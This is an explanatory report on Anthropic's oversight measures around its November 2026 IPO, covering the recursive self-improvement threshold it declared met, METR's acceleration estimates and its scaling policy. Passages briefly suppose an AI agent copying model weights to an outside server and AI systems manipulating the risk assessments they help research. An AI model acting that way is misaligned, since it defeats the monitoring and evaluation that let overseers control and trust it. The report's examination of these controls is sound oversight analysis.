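# Anthropic's oversight and internal controls around its November 2026 IPO

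## What did Anthropic announce, and in which documents?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, founded it with five other people. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose, given on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

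Anthropic went public in November 2026. During the same weeks, it told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI replaces the company's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress. Before and after that statement, it announced measures on security, monitoring, outside evaluation and the use of Claude to build later Claude models.

Anthropic announced the measures across its stock market filings, its safety policy and the policy's companion list of goals, and company posts. Several of the most concrete measures appear in an essay that Dario Amodei published on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading.

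### The share sale

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Most companies use Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its governance and the risks of investing. The SEC reviews the disclosures but does not vouch for them. The company can amend the registration statement until it takes effect, and may not sell the shares before then.

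Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26 and amended it on November 2, 10 and 17, as is routine before an initial public offering (IPO). In the first two amendments, it revised what it had told investors about its research. On November 2 it wrote that it might soon meet the threshold, and on November 10 that it had done so.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, gives the expected offering as 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company was selling about 801 million of those itself, so it would receive nearly all of the money. The final terms were higher, at 980 million shares for $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reports that the sale took place on November 19 and was the largest IPO on record, at an initial valuation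 of $1.5 trillion. The center is a critic of Anthropic and had led a public statement against it the day before, but its figure for the money raised matches the Associated Press's.

The new stockholders have little control over any of the measures, because a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and a separate trust elects most of the board.

### Recursive self-improvement and the safety policy

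Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors, with people doing little or none of the work. Each generation would produce the next, possibly faster than people could check the results. AI tools that speed up human researchers are not recursive self-improvement, though they may lead to it.

Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement as both a plan and a danger. Two days after the company filed its S-1, Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. This is one critical reader's summary of a very long document. A month later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legal "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The two positions are compatible,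 because a limit on every American developer would not put Anthropic behind its American rivals, though a limit on Anthropic alone might.

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 as a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the rewrite. The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8.

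The rewrite came with two companion documents, the risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the risk reports, which it publishes with some passages blacked out, Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risks from its models. The latest is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August. The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates, and Anthropic grades itself on them. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the archive page, lists a goal set in February to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. By January 1, 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program combined. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on October 6 and removed it from the Roadmap on October 19.

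### The documents by date

Outside evaluation is the clearest example of a measure that predates November. In a September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators working inside AI companies, joint work by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic later announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

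At the end of October, Mowshowitz took the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would accept evaluators unilaterally but would slow its research only if the whole industry did. By November 30 the company had gone somewhat further. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It had also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model for research on later ones, and had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improve. No rival had agreed to do the same.

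METR published one document in October and two on November 5. The October document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on the company's internal risk report, without the wider access announced that month. For the two November documents, METR saw extensive non-public data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) examines Anthropic's August conclusions on that subject.

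Among secondary sources, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the October version of the Roadmap, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the first two amendments side by side.

| Date (2026) | Document | What it contains | New in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report (Anthropic) | Assessment of catastrophic risks from the company's models | No |
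| August 31 | Company announcement | Security measures | No |
| September | Amodei's first essay on pacing | Three-step plan; commitment to embedded evaluators | No |
| October 15 | Post on evaluators (Anthropic) | Start of METR's employee-like access | No |
| October 19 | Frontier Safety Roadmap (EconoTimes) | Plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 | No |
| October 20 | Review of the risk report's misalignment section (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Outside check based on the internal report alone | No |
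| October 26 | S-1 (Anthropic) | Business, governance and risks, for investors | No |
| November 2 | Amendment No. 1 (Zinner) | Statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | Yes |
| November 5 | Assessment of research acceleration (METR) | Findings on AI's contribution to Anthropic's research, with most of the key evidence redacted | Yes |
| November 5 | Review of the risk report's section on automated research (METR) | Agreement that risks were low; view that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold | Yes, about an August document |
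| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Zinner) | Uncertain judgment that this one model does not meet the threshold | Yes |
| November 10 | Amendment No. 2 (Zinner) | Determination that Anthropic has met the threshold, given what it expects of future models | Yes |
| November 17 | Amendment No. 3 (Anthropic) | Preliminary size and price range of the offering | Yes |
| November 30 | Second essay on pacing (Amodei) | Training delay, waiting period, release pause, five principles for legislation | Yes, except the evaluators |
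| December 2 | Safety policy web page (Anthropic) | New "last updated" date; version 3.4 still current | Later |

The new date in the December 2 entry does not show what Anthropic edited, and the edit may not have changed the rules. Anthropic also logs other things on that page. In March 2026, for instance, it recorded a revision of its procedure for employees who report breaches of the policy, and in April it recorded an update to the Roadmap.

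The list of versions shows that Anthropic issued no new version of the policy between July 8 and December 2. The company therefore met the threshold, delayed a training run and adopted a waiting period without amending the policy that is supposed to govern such decisions. Amodei called the voluntary actions "first steps" that the company hopes to formalize over time.

The documents also differ in how easily Anthropic can revise them. Securities law penalizes material misstatements in a registration statement, and every amendment stays on the public record. Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy itself, and it published five versions between February and July. An essay on the chief executive's personal website is not binding, but investors and regulators can compare it with what the company does later. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a yearly account of progress toward the charter's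 purpose and ends with commentary from the trust. One of its five headings is the aim that AI safety become a universal practice "backstopped by law".

### Four kinds of status

Announcements of this sort run together what a company does, what it intends and what it would like others to do.

A measure is *in force* if it already operates, whether or not it is legally required. METR's access, the waiting period and the pause on general releases are all in force, but the evidence for them varies. METR has confirmed that it received non-public data, while the only evidence so far for the waiting period is Amodei's own statement.

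A measure is *scheduled* when Anthropic has named a date for it. Two examples are the framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, and the delayed pretraining, due to start in January. A scheduled date can still change. Constantin reports that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.

*Under consideration* covers steps that Anthropic has raised in public without committing to them. One is a longer waiting period. The current 14-day period is in force, but Amodei has described it as an experiment that may grow longer. Another is adding Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, to the list of evaluators. Anthropic and Hugging Face were in early discussions in October.

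*Proposed to lawmakers* means that Anthropic wants a legal rule that does not yet exist. Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits on recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

None of them binds anyone until Congress passes a law.

Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and has proposed a law that would extend them to the rest of the industry. If Congress never acts, Anthropic can continue its own arrangement or end it without breaking the proposed law.

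### Two meanings of "internal control"

For an AI safety researcher, an internal control is something that restricts, records or checks what a company's models and staff do. Anthropic lists several of these safety controls in its August risk report: protection of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), automated monitoring of how staff and AI agents use the models inside the company, review of code changes, and sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment that it should not be able to leave).

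To an accountant or securities lawyer, "internal controls" means internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep a company's accounts reliable. A typical one requires a second employee to approve large payments. US securities law requires listed companies to maintain such procedures and, after a grace period for newly listed companies, to report on how well they work.

Anthropic's financial controls could work while its controls on AI models fail, or the reverse. For example, its accounts could be accurate while an AI agent copied its model weights to an outside server, and an auditor who tested only the financial controls would have no reason to notice. A favorable report on internal control in Anthropic's future annual filings will therefore be evidence about its bookkeeping, but very little evidence about the measures in the table.

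## What threshold did Anthropic say it had met, and on what evidence?

Anthropic listed the speed of its own research among the risks in its prospectus, and it published three versions of the paragraph about it in fifteen days.

In the original S-1, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after it had happened. In the November 2 amendment, it added that this had already happened, without giving a date. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Anthropic based that forecast on internal estimates and its expectations for coming models, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

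The English wording comes from Zinner, whose newsletter lists a bot as co-author. However, two Chinese news items from November 3, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) and 杨's *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026), confirm the November 2 additions. IT之家, a technology news site, translated the passage at length, including Anthropic's concern that its models could improve faster than it can develop, test and deploy safeguards for them. Both items also report that Anthropic was considering a policy change to keep people in control of frontier development.

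The same amendment included Anthropic's third-quarter results, which showed revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). IT之家 observed that most outside attention went to those figures.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not on the observed performance of current models. According to Zinner's comparison, the company also deleted the sentence about not having designated any current model, but kept the admission that it had missed an acceleration in the past. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who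 did not follow the securities filings could easily have missed the news.

It is unclear whether Anthropic changed the paragraph again in the November 17 amendment, and no commentary on the offering appears to mention a change.

METR published its own estimate of Anthropic's research speed five days before the November 10 amendment, so Anthropic's word was not the only evidence. IT之家 noted that skeptics might take talk of imminent self-improvement as promotion, and a prospectus is also a sales document, but METR's estimate weakens that suspicion.

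### Two tests for one threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains two tests for the AI research threshold, and passing either is enough. A model passes the replacement test if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The doubling test concerns the pace of improvement from model to model, and Anthropic passes if it makes "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace. The November announcement is based on the doubling test.

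According to Zinner, the doubling test also requires that the automation of research or engineering plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. The test covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so it can be met before the doubling shows up in results.

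The doubling test covers a danger that the replacement test would miss, because a company could move twice as fast as before while still employing all its researchers. In a May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic updated the threshold sometime between the February and August risk reports.

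To illustrate the doubling test with invented numbers, suppose an index of model capabilities rises 15 points a year at baseline. Anthropic has doubled its pace if the index rises 30 points, or two years of ordinary progress, in one year.

Under the policy, Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has observed without that help. For example, if the index rose 15 points in an average year but 18 points a year during the best sustained stretch, a 30-point year would double the average but fall short of the 36 points the company needs.

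### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Anthropic says in the policy that doubling progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much the two differ. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted text.

A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and the quality of its algorithms. These two factors multiply, so their growth rates add. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress has to come from researchers improving the algorithms.

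In the example above, suppose computing power and algorithms each contribute 7.5 of the 15 points. If the total rises to 30 and computing power still contributes 7.5, algorithms must contribute 22.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms contributed 10 of the original 15 points, they must contribute 25, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

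Researchers' productivity must rise by more than the pace of algorithmic progress does, because they also need computing power to run experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which labor and experimental computing power matter equally, so the pace of progress varies with the square root of labor. Doubling the pace takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times, so researchers would have to become between four and nine times as productive.

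Under the same model, if AI made every researcher twice as productive and nothing else changed, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. The index would rise 18 or 19 points in the year instead of 15, well short of 30.

Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Her rough figure for the present is a tenfold gain in productivity, which she notes is close to what Anthropic's staff report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in informal Slack polls in October, staff put their own speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average.

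The agreement between the two numbers is weak support for either. Staff voted in the polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR had already discounted a more formal staff survey in its May review, partly because its earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, researchers would need a larger gain to produce the same doubling. Even so, a company whose staff feel twice as productive has probably not met the threshold.

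### The August estimate

Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written for security specialists, describes it as a 186-page document covering February to July. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

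Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster. The public text put the speedup at "less than a factor of 2" on leading indicators, which are measures that change before finished models and their benchmark scores do.

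In the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, Brinsa reports, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low. It also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

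"Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes both 1.97 and 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and it concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). No plausible measurement of research speed is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, but a company that must answer yes or no near the threshold can still answer "no" and be literally correct.

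METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, but it did not claim that Anthropic had reached the wrong answer. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it. If the minority was right, the models crossed the threshold almost four months before the November 10 filing.

Anthropic also had to consider what caused the acceleration. In the August report, it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it believed AI had since become "a key factor" in sustaining the faster trend. METR reached a similar view in November, with access to more data.

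### METR's November estimate

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It also looked at employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

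The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Its figures, which Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both report, vary considerably with the method.

| Basis of METR's estimate | Speed-up over the earlier pace |
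|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, drawing also on redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the main analysis understates the real uncertainty because it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The wide range in the next row comes from changing the assumption about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

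Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower result with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and weaken the case for a doubling. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would leave the case largely intact. METR did not publicly resolve the question.

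Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The newer, unreleased internal models make a lasting change of pace look more likely. Mowshowitz also compares METR's figure with two from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and a card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. Including the internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

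Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team was not unanimous. Chan and Huamani quote another comparison, in which METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. That is two years of progress in one, which is almost exactly how the doubling test is worded.

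METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors more important in late 2025. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would still have risen by about 20% without AI's contribution. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, according to Brinsa.

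However, the policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, not that Anthropic prove AI caused most of it. Even half of METR's 80% might be enough, so attribution to AI is less of an obstacle than the size of the speed-up.

From this evidence, Cotra argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She said that the pace was about double and that AI was probably the main reason, and she read the policy as requiring little more. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is relevant to the condition that the trend seem likely to continue.

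There is good reason to be less sure than Cotra. METR measured well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade, while the policy concerns progress in capabilities more generally. Much of the work in a research laboratory is less well specified, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and METR itself was uncertain how far the benchmark gains carry over to such work.

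The other reason is that METR's baseline differs from the policy's. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. If that pace was, say, 1.2 times METR's average, then twice the average is only about 1.7 times the policy's baseline. The public evidence is therefore fairly strong for a large acceleration, but weaker for an observed doubling as the policy defines it.

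A doubling would also differ from recursive self-improvement. Chan and Huamani report that METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### How Anthropic met the threshold without a model that meets it

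Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, is dated November 9, the day before the company told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

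The two statements are compatible because the doubling test is about a rate of progress, which takes several models to measure, while a system card covers only one. More importantly, Anthropic can meet the threshold based on progress it expects. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the index rose 27 points over the past year, short of the 30 that would count as a doubling. If early results from a model still in training led the company to expect another 20 points within six months, that would be a pace of 40 points a year. Anthropic could then say that it had met the threshold, although no current model had done so.

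There is a sound reason to let Anthropic declare the threshold met before a full year of doubled progress, because waiting would delay the safety measures tied to the threshold until after the period they were meant for. Benchmark scores lag behind the research. By the time a finished model gets a high score, the research behind it is months old, and the company may already be using the model to develop the next one. Anthropic had told investors that it noticed one acceleration only after it had happened.

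The word "expect" also creates a difficulty for the August report. Anthropic put its pace just under double and thought that AI would contribute more with each model, so it was close to expecting a doubling. Anthropic could reply that it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. That is a reasonable position, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgment. Anthropic could have defended an announcement in August with much the same reasoning it used in November.

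Outsiders can do little to check the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR saw forecasts of how a future model would perform, but Anthropic redacted them from the published assessment. Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to read it.

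In a post that Brinsa quotes, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR finished its work on October 29, twelve days before Anthropic announced its determination. Its assessment is independent evidence that Anthropic's research had accelerated, but METR did not review the determination that Anthropic gave to investors. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic promised to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

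## What does Anthropic's safety policy require once the threshold is met?

Anthropic lists five things it will do when it meets the AI research threshold in its safety policy, and it had already set goals for four of them in February. The policy does not require it to stop or slow its work at that point. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for every leading developer, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

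In its notes on version 3.4, the current one, Anthropic explained that it meant the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement".

### What Anthropic plans to do itself

Most of the policy's substance is in a table that sets out capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plan for each, and its recommendations for the industry. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic says it will:

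- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for problems
- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings
- become better at finding jailbreaks through its own red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its safeguards) than the participants in its bug bounty programs
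- publish risk reports on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside party

The table gives no dates for these items. In a footnote, Anthropic describes its column of plans as "an overview, not as indicating any separate or additional plans", so how firm each promise is depends on where else it appears. The first four items correspond to goals on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic introduced in February as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Only the reporting comes from rules in the policy itself.

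In the table below, a duty is something the policy's rules require Anthropic to do, an aim is a Roadmap goal, and a plan is anything else Anthropic says it will do. Anthropic took on even the duties voluntarily, and it can amend them.

| Item | Duty, plan or aim | Date | Status in the October Roadmap or since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security research projects | Aim | September 30, 2026 | Anthropic graded them complete |
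| "Eyes on everything" | Aim | January 1, 2027 | Unfinished |
| Alignment assessments | Plan | None; the related goal was due October 1, 2026 | Assessments continue; Anthropic retired the goal on October 19 |
| Internal red-teaming | Aim | January 1, 2027 | Anthropic graded it complete |
| Risk reports | Duty | Every three to six months | Latest published August 14 |
| Outside review of risk reports | Duty in some cases, otherwise a plan | Reviewers have 30 days to comment when review is mandatory | METR reviewed two sections of the August report |

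Anthropic met the threshold earlier than it had anticipated in its Roadmap. In the October version, it called it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. Its announcement that it had met the threshold came seven weeks before the target date for "eyes on everything", and the policy has no rule that brings that date forward.

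For its alignment goal, Anthropic had planned to test its arguments about Claude's alignment thoroughly, partly by checking whether its methods could detect deliberately misaligned models. It did some of this, but less than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how it wants Claude to behave, because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That was a reasonable basis for stopping, but it left the Roadmap without a dated alignment goal three weeks before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

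### What it recommends for the whole industry

Anthropic says what result developers across the industry should be able to demonstrate, but leaves them some choice of method. At the AI research threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" for three claims.

One requirement is that no user, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic expects this to take security at roughly level 4 of the five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Another requirement is that malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to cover everyone, including the chief executive.

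The developer should also argue that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic asks for especially high standards of evidence here, because AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and could manipulate it. This is already a practical concern, as the contents list of Anthropic's August risk report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

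Anthropic promises less at the AI research threshold than at some lower ones. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it expects to continuously meet the recommendations it makes to the industry, though it does not guarantee this. For models that reach the AI research threshold, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, and that it cannot make guarantees alone about "AI this advanced".

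### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's promise was much simpler. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic sorted the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and planned to define most of level 4 and above later.

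By early 2026, Anthropic was running out of time to do so. On February 10, it wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier, lower research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, it replaced its entire safety policy.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

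Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that newer models were available before the studies finished. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. The highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, since RAND had described the top security level it defined as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its upper safeguard levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

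Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but it also decides whether the argument is good. It partly concedes the problem with judging its own argument, writing in the policy that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment and that outside bodies should ideally be the judges.

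The text largely supports Mowshowitz. At the AI research threshold, a missing safeguard would not automatically stop a training run or a release. But the old promise was less rigid than it sounded. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model and that they made little difference to the risk. That may be correct, but the change shows that Anthropic could always weaken the standard instead of pausing. Since February, it no longer has to do so in public. Under the old policy, continuing without the required safeguards would have meant breaking a promise or visibly rewriting it.

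The policy's appendix on competitors still includes some conditional promises by Anthropic to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed the AI research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
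- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

These promises leave a large gap. If Anthropic and two rivals are all within months of a highly capable model, and one rival has weak safeguards, neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic gave this kind of race as its reason for the rewrite. It also admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so it will have to rely on its best judgment.

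The November announcement may have satisfied half of the first condition, since Anthropic based the announcement on what it expects of future models. The other half depends on rivals' unreleased models. Outsiders know little about those models, and Anthropic may not know much more.

In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The pretraining delay it announced in November suggests that one company can pause briefly without much harm to itself. The delay is much weaker evidence that a company could do the same for a year, which is closer to what the competition argument is about.

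### How Anthropic produces a risk report

The firmest remaining requirement is that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Each report covers every model that Anthropic had released to the public as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than those in an earlier report, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

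Staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. Afterward they send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

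The board and the trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, meaning that AI may be dangerous but Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If Anthropic also finds that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

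For each type of threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and discusses whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. Where applicable, it also discusses whether it meets the matching industry recommendations. It must explain why the benefits justify the risks, review its decisions to use new models internally since the last report, and account for any Roadmap goals it missed. The recommendations therefore have some effect, because Anthropic must discuss its shortfalls even though it has not promised to fix them.

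At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance received the unredacted report, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. In the public version, Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. It must share the report with a reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. The trust can also request a review at any time, though Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

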